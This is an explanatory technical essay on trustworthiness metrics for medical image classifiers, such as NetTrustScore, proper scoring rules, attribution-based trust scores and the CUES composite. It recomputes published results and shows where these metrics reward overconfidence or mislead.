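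NetTrustScore = accuracy × mean confidence when right + error rate × (1 − mean confidence when wrong)

For ResNet-50, this is 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435 = 0.777, which matches the published 0.776 apart from rounding. The results for the other three networks match the published scores to three decimal places. Accuracy appears directly in the formula for average question-answer trust, and in this test a hospital that ranked the networks by accuracy alone would have made the same choice as one that used the trust score. The Next Web's *These new metrics help grade AI models’ trustworthiness* (2020) nevertheless describes question-answer trust as "not about how many right predictions" a model makes.

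ResNet-50 had the highest NetTrustScore, but its confidence was not the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. It had the smallest difference between the two averages, and MobileNet-V2 had the largest, as Wong and colleagues point out. A difference in averages is only a rough guide to how well confidence ranks errors, and the published figures do not include an AUROC for failure detection. Still, the figures are no reason to think that ResNet-50's confidence would be the best guide to which answers to doubt.

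All four networks were also overconfident on average. ResNet-50's average confidence over all its answers works out to 0.808, about 5 percentage points above its accuracy. MobileNet-V1's was about 8 points above its accuracy.

Wong and colleagues were struck by how close the scores were. ResNet-50 was 11 percentage points more accurate than MobileNet-V1, but its NetTrustScore was only 0.063 higher, and they concluded that the smaller networks were quite comparable to it in trustworthiness. Part of this closeness comes from the formula. A typical wrong answer from MobileNet-V1 scored 0.485 and a typical right one scored 0.839, so turning a wrong answer into a right one adds only about 0.35, whereas it would add 1 to a count of right answers. Even if two networks did not differ in confidence, the gap between their NetTrustScores would therefore be only about a third as large as the gap in their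 accuracy.

The smallest gaps in the table may also be due to chance. An accuracy of about 65% measured on 2,500 images has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and MobileNet-V1 and ShuffleNet-V2 differ by only 1.6 points in accuracy and 0.010 in NetTrustScore.

### Why overconfidence can raise the score

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and attaches the same confidence to each. If that confidence is 0.9, the model is perfectly calibrated and its NetTrustScore is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the confidence is 1, the model is overconfident, but its score for the same answers rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.

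The reason is that the score changes in a straight line with confidence. For a group of answers that are right with probability p, the expected score at confidence c is

p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × c

The expected score rises with the confidence c when p is above one half, because the factor 2p − 1 is then positive, and falls with c when p is below one half. The expected score is therefore highest at c = 1 in the first case and at c = 0 in the second. When p is exactly one half, all values of c give the same expected score. The true probability p is thus never the single best value to report unless it is 0 or 1.

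However, a confidence of 1 for every answer is not always best. It would have given ResNet-50 a score equal to its accuracy, 0.756, instead of the 0.776 it received. With many categories, the most probable one can have less than an even chance of being right, and low confidence in such answers raises the score. In a two-category task, a model with reasonably good probabilities that picks the more probable category should be right at least half the time in any group of similar cases, so pushing all its confidences towards 1 raises the expected score.

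NetTrustScore has little to do with how well a model's confidences rank its errors, as two simulated models from Bernhardt and colleagues help to show. One model has accurate confidences, and the other has confidences squeezed between 0.9 and 1. When the chance of a right answer ranges from 0 to 1, the expected NetTrustScore is 0.67 for the accurate confidences and 0.52 for the squeezed ones. If that chance ranged from 0.5 to 1, as it could in a two-category task, the accurate confidences would still score 0.67, but the squeezed ones would score 0.74. The order of the two models reverses, even though they rank errors equally well in both cases.

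### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians have long studied how to score forecasts without giving forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a bet on rain. An organiser asks people for the probability of rain tomorrow, then pays them based on their answer and whether it rains. The organiser wants a payment rule that leads people who care only about money to report the true probability.

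Question-answer trust would be a bad rule for paying forecasters, because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and the organiser pays the stated probability in dollars if it rains and one minus that probability if it stays dry. The forecaster would earn an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars by saying 70%, but 0.70 dollars on average by saying 100%.

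Gneiting and Raftery give the standard definitions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). A scoring rule is proper if reporting their true belief gives a forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. They treat higher scores as better, while most recent work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

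The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is strictly proper. Applied to a classifier's answers, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For answers that are right with probability p, its expected value is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²

The term p × (1 − p) does not depend on the confidence c. The other term is zero when c equals p and grows as c moves away from p in either direction.

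The logarithmic loss is also strictly proper. For an answer given with confidence c, the loss is −log(c) if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. The next table applies these measures to the example with 90 right answers out of 100. It also includes NetTrustScore with β increased to 2.

| Confidence in every answer | NetTrustScore, β = 1 | NetTrustScore, β = 2 | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic loss (lower is better) |
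|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.724 | 0.100 | 0.362 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.100 | infinite |

The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are both best at a confidence of 0.90, the true share of right answers. The logarithmic loss penalizes overconfidence more heavily. A single wrong answer with a confidence of 1.00 makes it infinite, while the Brier score is the same at 1.00 as at 0.80.

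Accuracy is 90% in every row because it doesn't depend on confidence. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper, since exaggerating confidence doesn't change a forecaster's score. Valdenegro-Toro calls it not proper, but only because he defines "proper" the way Gneiting and Raftery define "strictly proper", which requires the true probabilities to be the only best forecast. On either definition, NetTrustScore does worse than accuracy in this respect, because it can penalise a model for having accurate confidence.

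Classifiers are usually trained by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. For two categories it is the logarithmic loss, and Mucsányi and colleagues prove that minimising it encourages the classifier's confidence to match its chance of being right. They caution that this applies to the training data. A flexible network can fit those data so closely that its confidence is much too high on new cases.

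Like NetTrustScore, the Brier score mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence. Its advantage is that changing a confidence that already equals the true probability can't improve the expected score.

### What the exponents do

Wong and colleagues suggest adjusting the exponents to suit the application. For clinical decision support, where a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, they propose raising β to penalise overconfidence more heavily.

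The formula has a different effect. Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the score of a wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.25 if its confidence is 0.5, and from 0.10 to 0.01 if its confidence is 0.9. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 scores 0 either way. The more confident of the first two answers loses a larger proportion of its score. But NetTrustScore is an average, so it depends on the absolute drop, which is 0.25 for the less confident answer and only 0.09 for the more confident one.

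Raising β therefore reduces the reward for being hesitant about a wrong answer but does not change the score of an answer given with complete certainty. In the example with 90 right answers, the advantage of a confidence of 1 over the accurate 0.9 grows from 0.080 to 0.089. With a very large β, almost every wrong answer scores close to 0, so a hospital that followed the advice would have a score that barely distinguishes a hesitant misdiagnosis from a confident one.

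Lowering β works better, but not well enough. With β at 0.5 and 90% of the answers right, the confidence with the highest expected score falls only from 1 to 0.997.

No other choice of exponents solves the problem. For the true probability p to be the best confidence, a tiny increase above p must gain as much on the right answers as it loses on the wrong ones. With positive exponents, this requires

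α × p^α = β × (1 − p)^β

The left side grows as p grows and the right side shrinks, so they can be equal for at most one value of p. A pair of exponents that worked for answers with a 70% chance of being right would fail for those with an 80% chance. A proper score would need a different formula, such as one based on squared differences or logarithms.

### The two-category case

Many medical classifiers choose between only two categories, disease and no disease. For these classifiers, NetTrustScore with both exponents at 1 is the average probability that the model gave to the true category. When the answer is right, question-answer trust is the confidence, which is the probability the model gave to the category it chose. When the answer is wrong, question-answer trust is one minus the confidence, which is the probability the model gave to the other category, the true one.

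This is the true-class probability that ConfidNet learns to estimate. With three or more categories, the two quantities can differ. For the earlier pneumonia patient, with probabilities of 0.60 for no disease, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.10 for tuberculosis, the true-class probability is 0.30, but question-answer trust is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The extra 0.10 is the probability of tuberculosis, which the patient does not have. Question-answer trust would still be 0.40 if the model had given pneumonia 0.01 and tuberculosis 0.39.

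Gneiting and Raftery discuss a closely related rule, the linear score, for forecasts of quantities such as temperature. The forecast is a probability density curve, and the score is its height at the value that occurs. They show that this "is not a proper scoring rule, despite its intuitive appeal". If a forecaster's true belief is a standard bell curve, reporting it gives an expected score of about 0.28. Reporting a very narrow block at the centre of the curve gives almost 0.40, although the forecaster expects the value to fall outside that block nearly every time. Their point extends easily to NetTrustScore, because the average probability of the true category is the same kind of score for a choice between two categories.

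The two-category result also means that NetTrustScore does not depend on the threshold, as long as confidence is the model's output for the answer it gives. Suppose a model's output for "malignant" is 0.20 for a tumour that is malignant. At a threshold of 0.50, the model answers "benign" with a confidence of 0.80, which is wrong and scores 0.20. At a threshold of 0.10, it answers "malignant" with a confidence of 0.20, which is right and also scores 0.20. Lowering the threshold could therefore change which patients have surgery without changing NetTrustScore.

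NetTrustScore can also rank a useless model above a better one when the disease is uncommon. In the 100-patient example, a useless model that answers "no pneumonia" for everyone with a confidence of 1 misses every case of pneumonia but has a NetTrustScore of 0.80. If the real model attaches the calibrated confidence of 0.88 to every answer, its NetTrustScore is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. The Brier score puts them in the right order, with 0.11 for the real model and 0.20 for the useless one.

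### Where the metrics are useful

The trust spectrum would show that the useless model fails on pneumonia. Grouped by true diagnosis, the model's scores average 1 for healthy patients and 0 for patients with pneumonia. Much of the practical value of these metrics comes from such breakdowns. In the ImageNet test, all four networks had very low averages for "screen" and "monitor", and the averages for "teapot" varied widely between networks. A developer could use these averages to decide which images to examine or collect next.

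A model can have a low average without being at fault. Screens and monitors often look alike, and one photograph may fit both labels. Mucsányi and colleagues show an ImageNet picture labelled "desk" that contains several other objects with their own ImageNet labels, and they argue that a network should not be too confident in any single label for it. Question-answer trust gives a low value to a correct answer given with low confidence, even when low confidence is appropriate. An X-ray with a faint shadow that could be pneumonia or a harmless scar would lower a medical model's score in the same way.

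The breakdown by right and wrong answers is also useful but easy to misread. For images of monitors, Hryniowski and colleagues found that the trust densities of ResNet-50's right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and they concluded that the two would be hard to tell apart. This conclusion follows only because the overlap was near the middle of the scale, where right and wrong answers with the same trust value have similar confidence. At a trust value of 0.9, a right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and a wrong one has a confidence of 0.1, so the densities could overlap completely while the confidences were far apart. Researchers should compare the confidences themselves to judge whether a model's confidence can be used to detect its errors.

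The metrics also require only the model's answers, its confidences and the true labels, so a hospital could compute them for a closed product that does not reveal its inner features. Wong and colleagues hoped that users would recompute them regularly to notice when a model stops being trustworthy because the data have changed. In a hospital, each check would have to wait for confirmed diagnoses, and a change in the score could also come from a change in the patients. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations, because some weather is harder to predict. Similarly, a product tested mostly on clear-cut X-rays could get a higher NetTrustScore than a better product tested on difficult cases.

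Wong and colleagues call their metrics "by no means perfect" and present them as a step towards better ones. They publish the accuracy and the two average confidences beside each NetTrustScore, so readers can see why two networks' scores differ. They also planned to replace the softmax output with better calibrated confidences, but this improvement could lower the score. If a two-category model is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, its NetTrustScore is 0.86. Correcting the confidence to 0.90 would make the model perfectly calibrated but lower its score to 0.82.

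## Scores built from doctors' markings or from several measures combined

NetTrustScore uses only a model's answers, its confidences and the true diagnoses. A network that recognised a disease from a hospital's label in the corner of the image could therefore score as well as one that recognised it from the lesions. In *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models for Automatic Diagnosis*, Parra, Ojeda and colleagues (2021) proposed a score that compares the parts of an image that influence a network with the parts a doctor has marked. Other researchers combine several measures, such as calibration, fairness and stability.

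### Comparing a network's evidence with a doctor's

Parra and colleagues studied ocular toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection of the retina that can cause vision loss. They used 160 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Asunción, Paraguay, on which an ophthalmologist had outlined the active lesions and old scars. They trained a small network from scratch and adapted two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, pretrained on ImageNet.

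They used integrated gradients to find out which pixels influenced a network. The method starts from a blank image, usually black, and changes it in small steps into the real photograph. At each step it measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output. A pixel's attribution is the average of these effects, multiplied by the difference between its final and starting values. A high attribution means the pixel moved the output towards "diseased".

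A Mann-Whitney test then pairs every pixel inside the lesions with every pixel outside them and computes the share of pairs in which the lesion pixel has the higher attribution. (The AUROC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients in the same way.) If the lesions had no special influence, this share would be about one half. The p-value is the probability of getting a share at least as high as the observed one by chance. An image passes if its p-value is below 0.05, and the trust score is the share of correctly classified diseased eyes whose images pass.

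| Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| ResNet18 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The two accurate networks got much lower trust scores than the inaccurate one, and Parra and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder for experienced doctors to trust. The chest X-ray papers report that trust can rise with no loss of accuracy. Both findings can be true, because a network can be confident and right while relying on pixels outside the lesions.

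### How much the inverse relation can bear

The test set was 20% of the data, or 32 images, so VGG16 and ResNet18 differ in accuracy by one image. VGG16 also has a higher trust score than ResNet18. The inverse relation therefore comes from comparing one weak network with two strong ones, and the weak one was also the only one not pretrained on ImageNet.

The appendix to *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models for Automatic Diagnosis* gives the results for each diseased eye. The small network passed on 8 of 12 eyes and VGG16 on 3 of 14, both of which match the table. ResNet18 passed on 1 of 14, or 0.07, which is half its published score. The appendix also shows that VGG16 misclassified one diseased eye, although its published sensitivity is 1.00.

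Only correctly classified eyes are scored, so each network is scored on a different set of images. This doesn't explain the result, because on the ten eyes that all three networks classified correctly, the small network passed on seven, VGG16 on two and ResNet18 on none. But the restriction makes the score less useful to a doctor, because missed infections don't lower it. False alarms don't lower it either, since a healthy eye has no lesions to compare.

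The printed decision rule seems to be reversed. It gives an image a trust value of 0 when the p-value is below 0.05 and 1 otherwise. As printed, it would give the small network a score of 0.33, VGG16 0.79 and ResNet18 0.93. The published scores fit the opposite rule much better, so the mistake is probably in the text, not the calculation.

The test also treats every pixel as independent evidence, although neighbouring pixels are usually much alike. In an image with 5,000 lesion pixels and 45,000 others, lesion pixels need to rank above the others in only 50.7% of pairs to pass. If the image contained a hundredth as much independent evidence, they would need about 57%. With the same reduction applied to every eye in the appendix, the small network would pass 6 times out of 12 and the other two would never pass, so this flaw alone doesn't change the ranking.

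Parra and colleagues introduce their method as a comparison of average attributions inside and outside the lesions, but the Mann-Whitney test compares ranks. Replacing the test with a comparison of averages puts the small network last. The average was higher inside the lesions for 8 of 12 eyes with the small network, 10 of 14 with ResNet18 and 14 of 14 with VGG16.

The two measures can differ because a few lesion pixels with very high attributions raise the average but add few pairs in which the lesion pixel has the higher attribution. VGG16 may have relied on a small, informative part of each lesion, which a doctor might find reasonable, but a few noisy pixels could also produce the same numbers.

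The choice of attribution method can matter as much. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) computes another trust score using explanations from SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. A random forest scored higher than a neural network with SHAP (0.850 versus 0.729) but lower with LIME (0.756 versus 0.812). Parra and colleagues list a comparison of attribution methods as future work.

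The evidence for an inverse relation is stronger for everyday photographs. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compares 84 networks with maps of the image regions that people find important. The more accurate networks agreed less with people. However, training networks to match the human maps as well as the labels weakened this trade-off. For one network, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level of agreement between people, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), and the retrained networks were also more accurate. The inverse relation therefore seems to depend on how researchers train networks, rather than being an unavoidable result of higher accuracy.

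No ophthalmologist judged the predictions in the toxoplasmosis study. Parra and colleagues assume that doctors will trust a network that relies on the lesions, and they leave a study with ophthalmologists to future work. Even a good match between an explanation and doctors' markings would show only that the explanation looks right to an expert. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, calls this plausibility and lists it as one of four criteria, along with consistency, fidelity and usefulness.

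### CUES: multiplying four components

Alqudah and Moussavi (2026), in *CUES*, combine four measures of a clinical prediction model, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Calibration (C) compares the model's Brier score with that of a model that gives every patient the average risk.
- Utility (U) is the model's net benefit across decision thresholds, as a share of what a perfect model would achieve.
- Equity (E) is one minus the difference in utility between two groups of patients.
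- Stability (S) is higher when utility changes little across random resamples of the patients.

Net benefit counts the sick patients a model detects and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one false alarm cancels one detected case. The pneumonia model from the 100-patient example detects 16 cases and raises 8 false alarms, so its net benefit is 16/100 − 8/100 = 0.08, out of a possible 0.20. At a threshold of 0.10, each false alarm would cancel a ninth of a detected case.

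The components are combined by multiplication:

CUES = (C × U × E × S)^(1/4)

If any component is zero, the whole score is zero, whereas a plain average of three perfect components and one zero would be 0.75.

Alqudah and Moussavi tested four standard classifiers on public tables of clinical data. The two-category tests covered breast cancer (569 cases), diabetes (768 cases) and heart disease. Some of the results were:

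| Data and classifier | AUROC | C | U | E | S | CUES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.903 |
| Breast cancer, support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.942 | 0.909 |
| Heart disease, logistic regression | 0.911 | 0.525 | 0.474 | 0.801 | 0.746 | 0.614 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.830 | 0.302 | 0.246 | 0.933 | 0.732 | 0.473 |

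They attribute the low score for diabetes to poor calibration and limited clinical benefit. Reporting the limited benefit is useful because an AUROC of 0.83 alone could suggest a more useful model. But the calibration component uses the Brier score, and *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) notes that this score reflects both calibration and sharpness, which is how far the probabilities move away from the average towards 0 or 1.

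Suppose a model gives half of its patients a risk of 0.3 and the other half a risk of 0.7, and both figures are right. Its Brier score is 0.21, against 0.25 for a model that gives everyone 0.5, so C = 1 − 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.16. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet its score is far below the 1 that Alqudah and Moussavi say such a model gets. The diabetes models may also have been well calibrated, on a disease that is hard to predict from eight measurements.

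The main experiments formed the equity component's two groups by splitting patients at the median of the first column in the data, whatever that column contained. In the standard breast cancer file, that column is the average radius of the cell nuclei, which is a sign of cancer and has nothing to do with fairness between groups of people. The support vector machine scores highest only because equity is included. Without it, logistic regression leads by 0.918 to 0.915.

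A further test on 500 people's body measurements used more meaningful groups. Average equity was 0.674 when people were grouped by waist-to-hip ratio and above 0.9 when they were grouped by age or gender, so a developer could raise the score by choosing groups that give a higher one.

Equity and stability are both calculated from utility, so the four components overlap. This may help explain why CUES ranked the two-category results almost exactly as AUROC did, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Within each data set, the two rankings differed only for classifiers with nearly equal AUROCs.

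CUES also doesn't correct for a faulty test. When Alqudah and Moussavi retrained an ensemble of classifiers on half of the diabetes measurements, its accuracy rose from 0.756 to 1.000 and its CUES from 0.446 to 0.905. Removing information is very unlikely to make a model perfect, so they most likely tested it on cases it had trained on.

### Setting trust beside performance

Sousa, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning models’ assessment*, compared five models that predict death within six months. They did not use a formula to combine measures. Their data were the records of 1,544 patients admitted to a hospital in Coimbra, Portugal, with a heart attack or unstable angina. The reference was GRACE, a points-based risk score common in Portuguese hospitals. One of the other four models was a rule-based approach that the team had developed earlier.

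They measured trust in three ways. Stability ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when similar patients get the same prediction. They define confidence as the width of the 95% interval around the model's performance, where narrower is better. Interpretability is the correlation between the model's ranking of risk factors and GRACE's ranking. They measured performance as the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity.

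| Model | Stability | Interval width (points) | Agreement with GRACE | Sensitivity | Specificity | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.506 | 8.4 | 1 | 84.0% | 62.1% | 72.1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.634 | 12.3 | 0.66 | 68.2% | 80.0% | 73.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.606 | 11.3 | 0.26 | 71.6% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| Decision tree | 0.648 | 17.7 | 0.66 | 70.8% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Rule-based approach | 0.506 | 11.2 | 0.83 | 73.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |

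Sousa and colleagues conclude that their rule-based approach offers the best compromise. GRACE gets a perfect 1 for interpretability by definition, so a model would score lower for using a real risk factor that is underweighted in GRACE. Sousa and colleagues point out that stability can also mislead, because a model that gives every patient the same answer is very stable.

Comparing methods by geometric mean involves a trade-off between missed deaths and false alarms, which matters to patients. Sousa and colleagues prefer the rule-based approach to naive Bayes partly because missing a patient who will die is usually worse than a false alarm. The same argument favours GRACE over the rule-based approach. Of every 100 patients who die, GRACE flags 84 and the rule-based approach 73. GRACE also raises more false alarms, 38 per 100 survivors against 23. The rule-based approach has the higher geometric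 mean, but a cardiologist may still prefer GRACE because it misses fewer deaths.

All these figures describe whole models. The team turned to individual predictions in *Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Paredes, Rocha and colleagues, 2024).

### Keeping the measures apart

Campagner, Angius and Cabitza (2023), in *A Question of Trust*, divide trustworthiness into six separate questions: how reliable the training labels are, how accurate the advice is, whether it reduces errors, how much each piece of advice is worth, how much individual doctors gain, and whether the model still performs well on different data.

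In the first case study by Campagner and colleagues, 13 radiologists looked for knee lesions in 120 MRI scans, before and after seeing advice from an AI system. Errors fell from 367 to 352 in about 1,550 decisions. The odds ratio for an error was 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.12, so by this measure the advice may have made no difference. Yet Campagner and colleagues report a statistically significant gain when they compare each radiologist's accuracy with and without the advice. Such a comparison can detect smaller effects, but the gain was only about one fewer error per 103 decisions.

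The same study shows why the quality of the doctors' markings matters. The radiologists agreed with the reference labels about 81% of the time. Campagner and colleagues estimate that a model trained on the majority vote of such readers, and reported to be 90% accurate, would actually be right about 80% of the time. The toxoplasmosis score relies on one ophthalmologist's outlines, with no estimate of how closely a second ophthalmologist's would match them.

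Their second case study tested a model that detects COVID-19 from blood tests. They trained it on 1,736 cases from two hospitals in Milan and calculated two robustness scores on three Brazilian data sets. Strong robustness measures whether the model does as well on the new data as on the Milan data, and it scored between 0 and 0.03. Weak robustness measures whether the model does at least as well as in the worst of several random splits of the Milan data. It scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on this measure, so a buyer's impression of the model would depend heavily on which score they saw.

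Campagner and colleagues define the value of a piece of advice as its confidence multiplied by a calibration score for answers with similar confidence. If that score is one minus the gap between confidence and accuracy, the product rewards overconfidence, as NetTrustScore does. For answers that are right 70% of the time, a calibrated confidence of 0.70 gives 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, but a confidence of 0.85 gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.

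### Choosing the weights

The cardiac results can show how much depends on the weights. Put the three trust measures on a scale from 0 to 1, by moving stability and agreement from their range of −1 to 1 and subtracting the interval width from 1. Then compare the rule-based approach with logistic regression:

| | Stability | Narrow interval | Agreement with GRACE | Equal weights | Stability counted twice |
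|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based approach | 0.753 | 0.888 | 0.915 | 0.852 | 0.827 |
| Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.877 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.835 |

The rule-based approach ranks first when the measures have equal weights but not when stability counts twice, even though the models and patients are the same. A hospital that cares most about treating similar patients alike has a reason to count stability twice, while one whose doctors already rely on GRACE has a reason to use equal weights.

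Equal weights can still favour one kind of measure over another. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) ranks models by a plain average of eight measures, to avoid favouring accuracy over reliability or bringing in subjective preferences. But three of the measures assess classification performance and five assess reliability or loss, so reliability and loss get five eighths of the weight. Adding another calibration measure would increase that share.

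Setting a pass mark also requires judgement. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* proposes an index that counts how many of four requirements a model fails, one of which is an ECE below a threshold such as 0.10. With that threshold, models with ECEs of 0.01 and 0.099 would both meet the requirement equally, and a model with an ECE of 0.101 would fail it.

Publishing the result under several weightings is more informative. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), which compares language models, gives performance a weight of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in turn, with the rest going to the quality of explanations. Readers can then see whether the same model scores highest each time or whether the best model depends on how much they value performance relative to explanations.

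One practical advantage of a composite is that calculating it requires measuring every component. A developer who reports CUES has to examine utility and differences between groups, which an AUROC alone would leave out. Alqudah and Moussavi insist on always reporting the four components beside the total, because the total doesn't show which of them is low.

*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) describes a layer that adds uncertainty estimates to medical decision-support models. The layer improved calibration but not selective classification. A score averaging the two would have risen, even though the layer would not have helped a hospital choose which cases to refer.

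## Experiments that set out to raise accuracy and trust score together

Researchers at the National Research Council of Canada and the University of Waterloo have published several papers on medical image models designed to be both accurate and trustworthy. Alexander Wong, who co-designed NetTrustScore, is a co-author. *Performance or Trust?* (He, Xi et al., 2021) argues that developers often have to compromise between accuracy and trustworthiness, and reports that changing the training loss removes the need for this compromise.

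The papers measure trust with the positive-class trust score, which averages question-answer trust over the patients who have the disease. A detected patient contributes the model's confidence, and a missed patient contributes one minus that confidence.

### Cross-entropy and AUC maximisation

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. With two classes, cross-entropy loss is the same as logarithmic loss, and it falls as the network gives the true diagnosis a higher probability. He and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks trained with this loss are too confident when they wrongly choose the more common class and too cautious when they correctly choose the rarer one.

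Some of that caution may be justified. Only 13.5% of the training images in their experiment came from patients with COVID-19. Suppose a shadow is four times as common in these patients as in others. If half the patients had COVID-19, a patient with the shadow would have an 80% chance of having the disease, but at 13.5% the chance is 38%. A network that has learned the training data well should output 0.38, which is too low for a test set where half the patients have the disease.

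AUC maximisation instead trains the network to rank diseased cases above healthy ones. Comparing every diseased training image with every healthy one would take almost 30 million pairs, so researchers use a substitute that is easier to compute. He and colleagues used the AUC margin loss, which Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*. If a is the average output for diseased images, b is the average for healthy ones and m is the desired gap, then

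loss = variance among diseased + variance among healthy + (m − (a − b))²

The last term adds to the loss only when the gap a − b is smaller than m. For example, suppose m is 1 and the outputs are 0.9 and 0.7 for two diseased images and 0.4 and 0.2 for two healthy ones. The averages are 0.8 and 0.3, and each variance is 0.01. The gap is 0.5, which is 0.5 less than m, so the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.27. Because the averages and variances are calculated within each class, a rare disease has as much influence on the loss as the healthy majority.

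An older version of this loss also penalised gaps that were too wide, which could push well-separated images back together. Yuan and colleagues removed that penalty. In August 2020, a combination of five networks trained with their loss took first place in CheXpert, Stanford's chest X-ray competition, with an average AUC of 0.9305, compared with 0.9299 for the runner-up.

AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so any output that always rises with the probability of disease gives the best possible ranking, as *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes. A network could output 0.90 for patients with a 38% chance of disease and still produce that ranking.

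The margin loss further restricts the outputs by pulling those within each class together and pushing the two classes apart. On the images used to train a melanoma model, Yuan and colleagues found that this loss produced two well-separated groups of outputs, while cross-entropy produced more mixed ones. The positive-class trust score rises when diseased patients receive higher outputs, so this pattern could raise the score without making the outputs more accurate as probabilities.

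### The 2021 experiment

He and colleagues trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, from two starting points. The first was supervised pre-training, in which the network learned to label ImageNet photographs. The second was self-supervised pre-training, which needs no labels, on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from before the pandemic. This used Momentum Contrast (MoCo), which trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. Because the two starting points differ in both method and type of image, comparing them can't show which caused a difference in results.

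They then trained the networks on COVIDx8B, a public collection with 15,952 training images, of which 2,158 showed COVID-19. They split these images into five parts and trained five models for each combination of pre-training and loss, leaving out a different part each time. They used the left-out part to choose the threshold and which version of the model to keep. They tested every model on the same 400 images, half of them from patients with COVID-19.

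The table gives the averages over five models. The accuracy column is calculated from sensitivity and specificity.

| Pre-training | Loss | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Positive-class trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Cross-entropy | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.940 | 0.929 ± 0.009 |
| Self-supervised | Cross-entropy | 0.924 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.879 ± 0.014 |
| Supervised | AUC maximisation | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.938 ± 0.010 |
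| Self-supervised | AUC maximisation | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.937 ± 0.010 |

With cross-entropy, the model with self-supervised pre-training identified 8 more of the 200 patients with COVID-19, but its trust score was 0.050 lower. With AUC maximisation, the trust score was almost the same for both kinds of pre-training. He and colleagues conclude that "we no longer need to sacrifice model trust for performance".

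For the self-supervised models, the trust score rose from 0.879 to 0.937, much more than it varied between the five models. Sensitivity fell from 0.924 to 0.919, or one more missed patient in 200, which is too small a change to matter. For the supervised models, the trust score rose by only 0.009, about as much as it varied from model to model.

### Where the higher score came from

If He and colleagues applied the formula as Wong and colleagues define it, we can tell from the published figures which answers raised the score. With two categories and a suitable measure of confidence, a model's confidence in its answer is at least 50%, so a missed patient contributes between 0 and 0.5 to the score.

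The self-supervised models trained with cross-entropy missed 7.6% of the patients. To reach an average of 0.879, their confidence in the patients they detected must have averaged between 0.910 and 0.951:

(0.879 − 0.076 × 0.5) / 0.924 = 0.910

0.879 / 0.924 = 0.951

The same calculation for AUC maximisation gives at least 0.975. The models found about the same number of patients but were more confident about those they found.

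On these test images, the extra confidence was justified, because every "COVID-19" answer from the models trained with AUC maximisation was right. But half of the test patients had the disease, and although there were no false alarms among the 200 healthy patients, the real false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1.5%. If 50 of 1,000 patients had COVID-19, such a model with a 1.5% false-alarm rate would detect 46 of them and raise about 14 false alarms. Only about 77% of its "COVID-19" answers would then be right, so a confidence of 0.975 would be far too high.

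The supervised models' higher sensitivity can explain the small rise in their trust score without any change in confidence. Sensitivity rose by 0.021, and replacing a borderline miss with a confident detection adds about 0.5 to that patient's score. Together these would add about 0.01 to the average score, as much as the whole rise.

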